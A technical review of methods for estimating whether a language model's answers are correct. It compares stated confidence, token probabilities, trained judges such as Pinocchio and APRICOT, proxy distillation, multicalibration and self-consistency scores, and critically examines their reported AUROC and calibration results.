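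Llama 4 Maverick, which rated the responses, may also have recognized wrong answers, since it saw the question and the explanation and gets 79% of MMLU-Pro right itself. Its instructions were to rate only how certain the response sounded. A small check on sentences with hedging words showed that it ranks "highly likely" above "unlikely", but this doesn't rule out that it also gave wrong answers lower scores. To the extent that it did, the score belongs with external calibrators rather than with the answering model's own statements.

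The comparison is hard on token probabilities, too, because the score averages over the whole explanation and not just the answer.

### High accuracy, poor uncertainty estimates

Tao and colleagues also conclude that an accurate model doesn't necessarily give reliable uncertainty estimates. Their own results contradict one of their examples, GPT-4.1, which they describe as poorly calibrated on token probabilities. Its ECE on that score was 0.074, one of the lowest of any model, though its token probabilities were only mediocre at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

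Phi-4-reasoning is a better example, with an accuracy of 91.5% and an ECE of 0.075 for its stated confidence, but an AUROC of only 0.58. In this it resembles Model A, the invented model that gave every answer the same confidence. By contrast, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters answered only 67% of questions correctly in its reasoning mode, but was among the best on all three scores.

The reported accuracy of Phi-4-reasoning is probably too high. Tao and colleagues dropped every response from which their program couldn't extract both an answer and a confidence, an average of 17% of responses. Reasoning models often ran out of tokens before they reached an answer. If this happened mainly on hard questions, the remaining questions were easier than the full set.

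Within the Qwen3 family, larger models generally gave better estimates, with little gain beyond the middle sizes. Instruction tuning and the reasoning mode both improved all three scores. Across all 80 models, AUROC was more than 10% higher in subjects such as mathematics and physics than in law, history and other subjects that depend on recall, which makes the estimates less useful for catching invented facts.

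### Round numbers near the top of the scale

Stated confidence tends to be high and to fall on a few round values. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found that reasoning models often gave confidences above 85%, in steps of five points, even when they were wrong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini had an average stated confidence of 0.91 and an ECE of 0.84 on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions.

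Confidence scores that are too high are poorly calibrated, and if they are also nearly identical, they barely separate right answers from wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that more than 98% of the confidence scores Gemma 4 31B gave on MMLU-Pro were exactly 100. If half of a model's answers are wrong and 98% of all its answers have the same score, the AUROC is only 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, even if the remaining 2% are all wrong answers with lower scores.

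### When the measuring method picks the winner

The result of comparing stated confidence with token probabilities can also depend on details that many papers don't report. Kim and Kang tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, giving 20 settings. In each, they kept the model's answer, its stated confidence and the grade fixed, and changed only how they measured the token score. The most important change was to the text before the answer. They placed the same answer after different prompts and measured the probability of its tokens each time.

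| Text before the answer | AUROC of token probabilities | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **The question and "Answer:", then the model's turn** | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| **The question, with "Answer:" inside the model's turn** | 0.549 | 0.702 |
| **An instruction to give only a short answer** | 0.721 | 0.702 |
| **The prompt that produced the answer and the confidence** | 0.757 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence easily beats the token score when the token score is computed with a bare question, but loses to it when the token score is computed with the prompt that produced the answer. Switching between the two prompts changed which score was better in 8 of the 20 settings by AUROC and in 8 by ECE, counting only changes too large to be noise. The average token score rose from 0.15 with the bare question to 0.73 with the original prompt, probably because a bare question leaves open whether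 the model should reply with a word or a sentence.

Kim and Kang varied three other choices: the rule for grading answers, the way of combining token probabilities and the formula for ECE. The prompt had the largest effect on the ECE gap between the two scores when they read the token score after a bare question, moving it by 0.287. The grading rule moved it by 0.181, the way of combining token probabilities by 0.054 and the ECE formula by at most 0.027. When the models answered by choosing a letter, the score with the better AUROC never changed.

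The last row of the table suits a user who wants to score the answer on the screen, because it uses the probabilities with which the model generated that answer. In that row, token probabilities also had a better average ECE than the model's stated confidence, 0.308 against 0.433. So for small models and short answers, a user who can see token probabilities has little reason to prefer the stated confidence. The experiment didn't include closed models or models that reason before answering.

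In a separate test of stated confidence, the researchers wrote the model's answer for it and let it generate only the probability. On average, a correct answer got just 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. It got less in 22% of pairs and the same in 46%, so the models ranked the two correctly 55% of the time if ties count as half. The AUROC of 0.70 in the main test compares answers to different questions, so these models may be better at recognizing hard questions than at recognizing wrong answers. On trivia questions, the standard form of a correct answer got 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form, a larger difference than the one between correct and wrong answers.

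### Confidence and the decision to answer

If a model's stated confidence were its real estimate of being right, it should affect what the model does. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested this with ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The prompt used the scoring rule described earlier, which deducts $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer, with $\lambda$ as high as 100. Answering raises the expected score only if the confidence is at least 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100.

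The models kept answering almost every question. On HLE, at penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 0.67, but its decision matched the rule in only 26% of cases. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding changed almost nothing. Their stated confidence stayed the same as the penalty rose, which is correct because a penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be true. But they also kept the same confidence cut-off for answering, when they should have raised it.

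The researchers then applied the cut-off themselves, using each model's stated number, and every model's score improved. On HLE, for example, GPT-5-mini went from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that divides the points by $1+\lambda$. They take this as a sign that the numbers carry useful information. However, all ten HLE scores remained below zero, the score a model would get by never answering, and most of the improvement on HLE could have come from answering less. The results were more encouraging on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where nine of the ten models averaged above zero across all penalties.

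Kumaran reports an apparently opposite result. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". The confidence ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two.

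Some of that difference would arise even if the stated confidence were the model's best estimate of being right. If a model abstained whenever its confidence fell below a cut-off, the confidence would predict abstention perfectly but correctness only imperfectly. To check, Kumaran removed from the stated confidence everything that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that didn't reason first, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Part of the stated confidence seems to reflect a tendency to stand by an answer, whether or not it is right.

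The two studies are compatible. Under fixed instructions, models tend to withhold answers they rated as low-confidence, but they don't withhold more when the penalty for an error is raised. A developer who wants a stricter cut-off has to enforce it in the application.

### Longer reasoning and a second look

Verbalized confidence matters most for reasoning models, because their token probabilities are often unavailable and hard to interpret. In Kumaran's tests on reasoning models, verbalized confidence ranked answers better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. On non-reasoning models, token probabilities had generally ranked answers better.

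Mei and colleagues studied four reasoning models from the winter of 2024–25: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. The models were well calibrated on ARC-Challenge and on MMLU, an older and easier relative of MMLU-Pro, but poorly calibrated on GPQA, SimpleQA and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no puzzles. Across the five benchmarks, a model's ECE tended to rise as its accuracy fell, with correlations from −0.69 for Claude to −1 for Gemini. This happens when a model states much the same high confidence on every benchmark, because it then looks well calibrated wherever it is usually right.

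They then varied the length of the reasoning in Claude and o3-mini, the two models where this was possible. They conclude in the abstract that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident, but the detailed results are mixed. Averaged over the benchmarks, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% and ECE fell by 5.5%. The overconfidence appeared on SimpleQA, where accuracy barely rose but ECE rose a good deal. Longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, so it seems to help calibration where it helps the model find the answer.

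Mei and colleagues also had models review their own reasoning in a fresh session, without changing the answer. In one example, a model dated an artist's commission to 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. The review described the date as a guess based on biography, and the model's confidence fell to 20%.

A neutral request to reconsider slightly worsened the average ECE of the three models tested, while an instruction to look for flaws improved it, most of all on SimpleQA. Reviewing helped o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. The study measured calibration but not AUROC, so it doesn't show whether reviewing lowers confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones. Subtracting 20 points from every confidence score would also improve an overconfident model's ECE.

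### Rescaling a badly scaled score

Defenders of verbalized confidence reply that most of these complaints are about the scale of the stated confidences, which a developer can correct with labelled questions, as with Model B. For example, a model might answer 100 test questions, get 70 right and never give a confidence below 90%.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Rescaled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
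| **100%** | 60 | 51 | 0.85 |
| **95%** | 25 | 14 | 0.56 |
| **90%** | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |

These numbers are poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.27 if each stated value has its own bin, but their AUROC is 0.73. Replacing each number with the observed share of right answers at that value brings the ECE on these questions to zero and leaves the AUROC unchanged. Standard methods such as Platt scaling and isotonic regression do roughly this. Keeping only the answers marked 100% would cut the error rate from 30% to 15% but discard 40 answers.

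How much this helps depends on how well the model's stated confidence ranks its correct answers above its wrong ones, and estimates of that differ. In the tests by Tao and colleagues, the stated numbers of many strong models had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.79. Kumaran's four non-reasoning models reached only 0.51 to 0.68. Both studies tested GPT-4o, and even its 0.71 on MMLU-Pro in the tests by Tao and colleagues is above Kumaran's range. Tao and colleagues let the models write a short explanation before stating a number, which may account for some of the difference.

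Rescaling can't improve the ranking given by Gemma 4's column of 100s, just as it couldn't help Model A. Asking for a full distribution or averaging the numbers over several samples may spread them out, though extra samples take more compute. The correction also has to be fitted on questions like the ones users will ask. The models that Mei and colleagues tested were well calibrated on ARC-Challenge and overconfident on SimpleQA, so a developer who fitted the correction on easy science questions would leave the model overconfident about obscure facts.

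## Training a second model to judge a single answer

A second model that reads the answers might distinguish between two that the first model marks 100%, which rescaling can't do. Developers train this second model, called an external calibrator or judge, on questions with known answers so that it learns which kinds of response tend to be wrong. Once trained, it needs only the text of the question and one answer, so it works on a black-box model. It also always returns a number, whereas the Mistral model that Karmakar and Chatterjee tested sometimes gave no readable confidence.

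The main advantage of a judge is that it can learn from errors that the answering model's stated confidence doesn't reflect. If a model often gets the patron gods of cities wrong but always states 95% confidence, a judge can learn to give a low score to the answer "Corinth" on such a question. But the developer has to collect labelled answers, and the judge may do badly on questions unlike those it was trained on.

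### APRICOT

Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, built an early judge of this kind, called APRICOT. They had the answering model respond to about 12,000 training questions and graded the responses. A text encoder turned each question into a list of numbers, and a clustering program grouped questions with similar numbers. They then trained DeBERTaV3, a small language model, to predict the answering model's accuracy on the whole cluster from one question and its answer. For answer $i$ in cluster $\mathcal{C}(i)$, training minimizes

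$$\Big(\hat p_i-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}(i)|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{C}(i)}y_j\Big)^2,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the judge's score and $y_j$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model gets six of ten questions about Greek gods right, the target is 0.6 for all ten answers.

This gives the judge a training target without repeated sampling. But the target probability is the same for the six right answers as for the four wrong ones, so training teaches the judge to recognize hard kinds of question more than wrong answers. Ulmer and colleagues also trained a version to predict directly whether each answer was right, and report that the cluster targets gave better calibration overall. They tested the method on GPT-3.5 and on Vicuna, an open model with 7 billion parameters, training a judge for each. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), a thesis with a chapter on APRICOT,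 calls the direct version a viable alternative and warns that the judge is vulnerable to unfamiliar data and may have learned shortcuts.

### How Pinocchio works

Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, train a single judge on the answers of seven models and predict right or wrong directly. They start from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that accepts text and images. Its input consists of the name of the benchmark, the name of the answering model, the question, the first 800 characters of the answer and any image. The prompt ends by asking whether the answer is correct, with the options (i) for no and (ii) for yes. The judge's logits for these two options give the score:

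$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{e^{z_{ii}}}{e^{z_i}+e^{z_{ii}}}.$$

This is the softmax of the judge's own logits, so the answering model still supplies only text.

Strong models make few errors on popular benchmarks, which leaves a judge little to learn from, so the researchers favoured benchmarks on which these models score between 20% and 80%. They chose 20 benchmarks, including SimpleQA, GPQA Diamond and HLE, and 11 of the 20 contain images. The training set has 32,419 answers from Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi 3, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5. Refusals count as wrong. All answers to the same question go into the same set, either training or test, so the judge can't score well on the test set by memorizing questions. Training takes two to three hours on four graphics processors, and scoring an answer takes about a tenth of a second.

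The main test compares Pinocchio with other single-answer methods on 1,953 held-out answers:

| Method | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pinocchio** | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |
| **Stated confidence and answer length combined** | 0.649 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
| **Stated confidence, rescaled** | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
| **Stated confidence, as given** | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| **GPT-5-mini as an untrained judge** | 0.532 | 0.257 | 0.110 |

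The poor result for GPT-5-mini suggests that asking another model to judge an answer isn't enough, and that the labelled errors matter. Jev, a commercial model built to make yes-or-no decisions, did slightly better than the best baseline in the table. Its AUROC on the text-only answers was 0.666, compared with 0.868 for Pinocchio.

The comparison could have been more favourable to stated confidence. Hayes and colleagues asked for one number, the weakest of the three forms that Wang, Ma and Liu compared. Hayes and colleagues also break the baselines down by model only for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, the weaker models in the training set.

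### What the 0.863 includes

Much of Pinocchio's AUROC could come from information about which benchmark a question belongs to. In the test set, accuracy ranged from 17% on HLE to 88% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. Based on the published figures, a score that gave each answer the average accuracy of its benchmark, without using the question or the answer, would have an AUROC of about 0.75. This is higher than any baseline in the table, but the baselines didn't have the benchmark's name.

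Without the names of the benchmark and the answering model, Pinocchio's AUROC falls from 0.863 to 0.813. Removing only the model's name lowers it to 0.850, so the benchmark's name seems to matter more. A customer's question doesn't come with a benchmark label, which makes 0.813 the better guide to ordinary use. Narrower comparisons give lower figures still:

| Answers compared | Pinocchio's AUROC |
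|---|---|
| **All held-out answers, with both labels** | 0.863 |
| **All held-out answers, without labels** | 0.813 |
| **Answers from the same benchmark (average of 20)** | 0.793 |
| **Different models' answers to the same question** | 0.726 |

The last row covers 397 questions that some models got right and others got wrong. Hayes and colleagues argue that a predictor that ignored the answers would have an AUROC of 0.5 here, because each question has both right and wrong answers. But the input also names the answering model, so a predictor could exceed 0.5 just by giving stronger models higher scores. To control for this, the researchers swapped answers between models and left the names in place. Pinocchio still tended to give correct answers higher scores, with an AUROC of 0.705, so it does use the answer's content. It doesn't depend much on hedging, since adding or removing words like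 "maybe" changed its AUROC by less than 0.02.

It is less clear how a small judge can assess much stronger models. A version with 0.8 billion parameters did about as well as the one with 8 billion, although it must store far fewer facts. This suggests that the judge relies mostly on the type of question and the form of the answer, and only a little on checking the answer against those facts.

On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, about 25 of the test answers were right, and Pinocchio gave nine of them less than a 10% chance of being correct. Many of the right answers that it scored low, on SimpleQA and elsewhere, were very short or in an unusual format, though the researchers caution that this may not be the cause. For example, if a user asked for the shortest possible answer to a question about Zeus, Pinocchio might flag the correct answer, "Olympia", as an error.

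With a cut-off that limited errors to 10%, an application could keep 27% to 35% of the answers, depending on the model. Limiting errors to 5% would leave 14% to 21%. Only about half the test answers were right to begin with, so an application with easier questions could keep more.

### New models and new subjects

A judge that needed retraining for every new model would be of limited use. Hayes and colleagues tested Pinocchio on thirteen models from eight organizations whose answers weren't in the training set. Its AUROC averaged 0.814, ranging from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 380 answers from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after the judge was trained, its AUROC was 0.804.

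The mix of models in the training set made a large difference. A judge trained only on answers from the four strongest models averaged 0.649 on eleven models it had not seen. Adding answers from GPT-5-mini raised the average to 0.778, and adding GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 raised it to 0.814. Most of the eleven were weaker than the original four, and weaker models make kinds of errors that strong ones rarely make.

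The thirteen models were new to the judge, but it had already trained on the benchmarks. To test the judge on unfamiliar benchmarks, the researchers left five at a time out of its training set, and AUROC was almost the same on those (0.875) as on the ones they kept (0.877). However, closely related benchmarks often stayed in the training set. When the researchers left out HLE, for example, they kept the version with images. When they left out whole subject areas instead, the judge ranked answers less well, though they don't say by how much.

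All these results come from Pinocchio's developers. They have released the code and the smaller version, so other researchers can repeat the tests on their own questions.

### Repeated sampling on hard questions

The most surprising result is how poorly repeated sampling performed. Hayes and colleagues drew ten answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B, on 700 questions from seven text benchmarks, and computed five kinds of agreement score. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.476 and the best of the five had 0.574, compared with 0.811 for Pinocchio. Drawing 40 answers instead of ten didn't help, and the results were similar for two larger open models. The same semantic entropy program reached 0.740 on TriviaQA, so its low score wasn't simply due to a faulty program.

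They give two reasons. On hard problems, the model sometimes follows the same wrong line of reasoning every time. The helper model that groups answers by meaning learned from pairs of short sentences and can't reliably compare several paragraphs of reasoning. The second problem comes from this way of grouping answers, not from sampling, since on multiple-choice questions such as those in GPQA a program could count how often each final letter appears.

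Pooling the seven benchmarks also favours Pinocchio over agreement scores, which don't use the benchmark's name. Llama was right on 53% of the questions from LiveBench, a regularly updated set of reasoning and coding tasks, but on only 2% of those from SimpleQA. A score based only on Llama's accuracy on each benchmark would have an AUROC of 0.81, the same as Pinocchio's. Pinocchio had no training data from Llama, but even a score that ranked the benchmarks by the accuracies in the main test would reach about 0.73.

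Comparing answers within each benchmark removes this advantage. Averaged over the seven, Pinocchio's AUROC is then 0.745 and that of the best sampling method is 0.632. Three of the benchmarks have six right answers or fewer, too few for a meaningful figure. Results on the other four were uneven:

| Benchmark | Llama's accuracy | Pinocchio | Best sampling method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LiveBench** | 53% | 0.951 | 0.682 |
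| **ChemBench** | 43% | 0.583 | 0.579 |
| **GPQA** | 29% | 0.598 | 0.556 |
| **HLE** | 14% | 0.869 | 0.630 |

The judge is clearly better on LiveBench and HLE. Neither approach is much use on the chemistry questions in ChemBench or the science questions in GPQA. The experiment therefore supports using a trained judge for some hard tasks, but the judge's advantage is inconsistent across benchmarks and smaller than the gap between 0.811 and 0.574.

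### Correcting the scale with labelled answers

In the main test, rescaled stated confidence had an ECE of 0.009, much lower than Pinocchio's 0.107. The comparison is uneven because the researchers fitted the rescaling to half of the test answers and left Pinocchio's scores as they were. The low ECE also means little by itself, because rescaled stated confidence, like Model A, is well calibrated but separates few right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score of 0.231 is only slightly better than the score of about 0.25 that would result from giving every answer the average accuracy as its confidence.

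There are two common ways to rescale a score. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of some labelled answers:

$$c'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(ac+b)}},$$

where $c$ is the original score, $c'$ is the new one, and $a$ and $b$ are the two numbers that fit the labels best. With $a=4$ and $b=-3$, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.65 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.27. As long as $a$ is positive, the answers stay in the same order and AUROC doesn't change.

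Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting set of values that never go down as the original score goes up, without assuming a particular curve. Suppose equal numbers of answers have scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the shares of right answers are 40%, 55%, 45% and 80%. The middle two shares are out of order, so the method merges them and gives both groups the value 0.5. This creates ties, which can slightly raise or lower AUROC. Isotonic regression is more flexible than Platt scaling, but with few labels it can fit chance variation.

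Pinocchio needs this kind of correction on unfamiliar models. Its ECE was between 0.21 and 0.30 on four unseen open models. With 100 labelled answers from each model, Platt scaling cut the average ECE from 0.259 to 0.076, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.058. On subject areas left out of training, Platt scaling with about 100 labels cut ECE from 0.271 to 0.050, but it could not restore the ability to rank answers that the judge had lost there.

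### Imitating the closed model

In *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a small open model, called a proxy model, to imitate a closed one. They then use the proxy's uncertainty about an answer as a substitute for the closed model's. The method doesn't need answers labelled right or wrong.

The process begins with 100 prompts, half from the test dataset's subject and half from ordinary conversations. The closed model answers each prompt 15 times, once at a temperature near zero and 14 times at a higher one. The researchers keep the low-temperature answer and the nine others most similar to it, which gives 1,000 examples. The proxy, usually Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, learns to predict these answers token by token. Meanwhile, a second small model, the discriminator, learns to tell the proxy's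 answers from the closed model's. The proxy's training loss combines the two aims,

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}},$$

where the first term is low when the proxy predicts the closed model's tokens well, the second is low when its answers fool the discriminator, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

To score a new answer, the software feeds the question and the closed model's answer into the proxy and reads the proxy's logits at each token. The score builds on the method of Ma and colleagues, which keeps the information that softmax discards. It multiplies two quantities: how evenly the evidence is spread over the top $K$ candidate tokens, and how little evidence there is in total. The second is

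$$\mathrm{EU}=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha_k+1)},$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the logit of candidate $k$, or 0 if the logit is negative. For two candidates with logits of 2 and 1, this is 2/5 = 0.4. For logits of 12 and 11, it is 2/25 = 0.08, although softmax gives the same probabilities in both cases. The uncertainty of the answer is the average product over its least certain tokens. (Logit Magnitude, described earlier, treats larger logits as a sign of more uncertainty, so researchers don't agree on how to read them.)

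With GPT-4 as the closed model, Cui and colleagues report relative improvements of 18.2% in AUROC and 22.9% in AUPR over the best black-box alternative. Averaged over three question sets, AUROC rose from 0.620 to 0.732 and AUPR from 0.743 to 0.913. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the share of right answers among those kept, averaged over all cut-offs, so it depends on accuracy as well as ranking.

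The AUPR figures should be treated with caution. On the biomedical questions in BioASQ, the proxy and semantic entropy had similar AUROCs (0.70 and 0.66) but very different AUPRs (0.87 and 0.58). Such a large gap is hard to explain if both methods were evaluated on the same answers with the same grades.

The method assumes that a small model that imitates a large model's text also shares its uncertainty. This is doubtful because the training data are filtered to remove the answers that differ most from the low-temperature answer. If GPT-4 answered "Olympia" half the time and "Corinth" three times in ten, the filter would tend to keep the "Olympia" answers and remove the "Corinth" ones. The proxy would then learn GPT-4's preferred answer but not how often GPT-4 gives a different one.

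The results also suggest that the method doesn't work mainly by imitating the target model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the best alternative method for GPT-4 had an AUROC of 0.661. Llama 3 reached 0.778 before training on any of GPT-4's answers, and 0.808 after. With Llama 2 70B as the target, the trained proxy scored 0.802, compared with 0.722 for a similar method applied to the target's own logits. A faithful copy of the target's uncertainty shouldn't do better than the original, so the proxy seems to act at least partly as a second opinion. That may still be useful, but it isn't an estimate of GPT-4's own uncertainty.

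### Calibration within subgroups

A judge can be calibrated overall and still be badly wrong about particular kinds of question. If it is too confident about medicine and not confident enough about history, the two errors can cancel in the average. Multicalibration requires the scores to be calibrated within every one of a chosen set of groups, which may overlap. For a score $f$ and a group $g$, the calibration error is

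$$K(f,g)=\sum_v \Pr[f=v\mid g]\,\big(v-\Pr[\text{right}\mid f=v,\,g]\big)^2,$$

where $v$ runs over the values the score can take. The method looks for the group and score value with the largest error, weighted by how many answers it affects. It replaces the score of those answers with their actual share of right answers, and repeats this until the error is small in every group.

Earlier researchers used topics as groups. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, add groups based on the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A labelling model reads this reasoning and answers ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, corrects an earlier step or seriously considers more than one answer.

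One example concerns answers about computer security that a topic-calibrated score had placed between 70% and 80% confidence. Their average confidence, 76.1%, was close to their accuracy, 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the reasoning had treated several options as plausible, compared with 90.6% for the rest. The example covers fewer than 100 answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

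Platt scaling would give all these answers nearly the same new score. Multicalibration can separate them because it corrects each group differently, so it can improve discrimination as well as calibration. In tests on four benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, adding the reasoning groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with using topic groups alone. On MMLU, the Brier score fell from 0.127 to 0.112. Calibration within topics stayed about the same, which suggests that the improvement came mostly from better separation of right and wrong answers.

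The corrections only partly carried over to other benchmarks. Fedorova and colleagues fitted them on one benchmark and tested them on another, in all twelve possible pairings. Adding the reasoning groups helped every time, and the corrected scores beat the uncorrected ones in eleven pairings. The exception was a correction fitted on PopQA, a set of questions about less well-known subjects, where the model was right only 21% of the time, and tested on MMLU, where it was right 83% of the time. This worsened the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.269.

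The method accepts any starting score, so a black-box user could apply it to stated confidence or to a judge's score. The experiments used the probability that Qwen3-8B gave to "True" when asked whether its own answer was correct, and this score requires access to token probabilities. The reasoning groups require the text of the model's reasoning. If the provider withholds that text, the user can still correct the scores by topic.

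## Does agreement between answers show that they are right?

Scores computed from a model's own distribution over answers can't identify an error that the model makes every time, although a judge trained on labelled errors can. Suppose a model gives "Corinth" a probability of 0.99 whenever someone asks about Zeus. Ten samples will usually all be "Corinth", so self-consistency is 1, semantic entropy is 0 and G-NLL is 0.01. A model that gave "Olympia" a probability of 0.99 would get the same scores, so token probabilities don't help distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

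The argument doesn't cover a model's stated confidence or its hidden states. These may contain information that the model's answers don't, but only experiments can show whether they do.

### A case with 100 questions

How much this matters depends on how many errors are of this kind. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions ten times.

| The ten answers | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
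| **All agree** | 82 | 70 | 12 |
| **Don't all agree** | 18 | 9 | 9 |

If an application flags every question with any disagreement, it catches 9 of the 21 errors and also flags 9 right answers. Of the 82 answers it lets through, 12 are wrong, so the error rate falls only from 21% to about 15%. A more refined agreement score can't do much better, because it can't separate the 12 consistent errors from the 70 consistent right answers. Even if it ranked the 18 flagged answers perfectly, its AUROC would be only 0.68.

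A better model could make the filter less useful. If a new version fixed six of the nine inconsistent errors and none of the consistent ones, accuracy would rise to 85%, but the filter would catch only 3 of the remaining 15 errors.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found roughly this pattern in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 all meant the same as the greedy answer. On science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. The label depends on how the answers are sampled. A wrong answer with probability 0.9 has a 21% chance of appearing in all 15 samples, and a higher temperature would produce more variation.

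### The consistency hypothesis

On average, answers that agree with each other are more likely to be right. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption in three versions and tests it. The last column applies the three versions to the ten Zeus answers used earlier (six Olympias, three Corinths and one Athens), with a similarity of 1 between answers that name the same city and 0 between answers that name different ones.

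| Version | Claim | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| **Sim-Correct** | A right answer is more similar to the other right answers than a wrong answer is | 1 against 0 |
| **Sim-Separate** | Right answers are more similar to each other than wrong answers are to each other | 1 against 0.5 |
| **Sim-Any** | A right answer is more similar to all the other answers than a wrong answer is | 0.56 against 0.17 |

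Only Sim-Any is useful for scoring new answers, because the user doesn't know which ones are right. But it is also the version that fails when the majority is wrong. If the true answer were Corinth, Sim-Any would give 0.22 for right answers and 0.48 for wrong ones.

Xiao and colleagues used eight datasets: three for question answering, two for news summarization, and three for translating questions into database queries. For each item they sampled 30 outputs, five at each of six temperatures. They mostly measured the similarity of two outputs as the number of words they share divided by the number of words that appear in either. They split each dataset at random into groups, ran a one-sided t-test in each group, and counted the groups in which right outputs were significantly more similar than wrong ones.

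The average difference was in the predicted direction on all eight datasets and for all three versions, and it was largest for Sim-Correct. Average similarity also worked as a confidence score. The best variant had an AUROC of 0.85 on CoQA, 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.76 on the database queries in Spider, compared with 0.75, 0.74 and 0.62 for average token probability. (They report an AUROC of 0.18 on CoQA for eccentricity, an older agreement measure. This is so far below guessing that its sign was probably reversed, and flipping it gives 0.82, close to the new scores.)

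The t-tests probably overstate significance, because they treat the pairs as independent although each output appears in 29 of them. A larger problem is that many wrong answers can be consistent even if right answers are more consistent on average. In the 100-question case, all ten samples agree for 89% of the right answers and 57% of the wrong ones. The hypothesis holds, but an agreement score can't detect more than half the errors.

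The models in this study are also old, and training may weaken the effect. On two of the three database datasets, the hypothesis held less strongly for a model fine-tuned on the task than for one given only a few examples in its prompt. Xiao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes wrong outputs less varied. But the two models were built on different base models, so fine-tuning may not be the cause.

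### Detecting errors that never vary

Tan and colleagues also measured how well existing methods detect self-consistent errors. For each combination of four models and two datasets, they built one test set in which all the wrong answers were self-consistent and another in which none were. The table gives the range of AUROC over the eight combinations.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
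|---|---|---|
| **Semantic entropy** | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| **Probability of the answer** | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| **P(True)** | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| **Hidden-state probe, trained on the same dataset** | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy is nearly guaranteed, since the researchers picked these errors because the samples agreed. The other rows are more informative. The probability of a single answer does little better than guessing, as expected from the argument. The probe does much better, so the hidden states seem to contain some information about the error that is missing from the answers. Part of that advantage is specific to the training dataset, since probes trained on one dataset scored only 0.69 to 0.79 on the other.

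### False claims that follow from earlier ones

In a long text, one error can make the next error consistent across samples. Once a model has written that Zeus was the patron god of Corinth, its next sentence may describe his temple there, and every resampled version of that sentence may also mention Corinth.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for this effect in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Among claims that a web check had failed to support, he compared the first in each run of false claims with those directly after it. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims. In the largest model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167. Later claims outnumbered first ones by 10,900 to 2,858, although the ratio shrank from six to one in the smallest model to about two to one in the largest.

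Chakrabarti explains this by comparing the model's token distribution $p_M$ with that of a stronger model, $p_O$. With $\delta=\log p_M-\log p_O$, averaged over the tokens the first model might pick,

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]=\mathrm{KL}(p_M\,\|\,p_O)^2+\mathrm{Var}[\delta].$$

The first term is the square of the average gap between the two models, and the second measures how much the gap varies from token to token. No score based on $p_M$ alone can measure this variation, because it depends on $p_O$.

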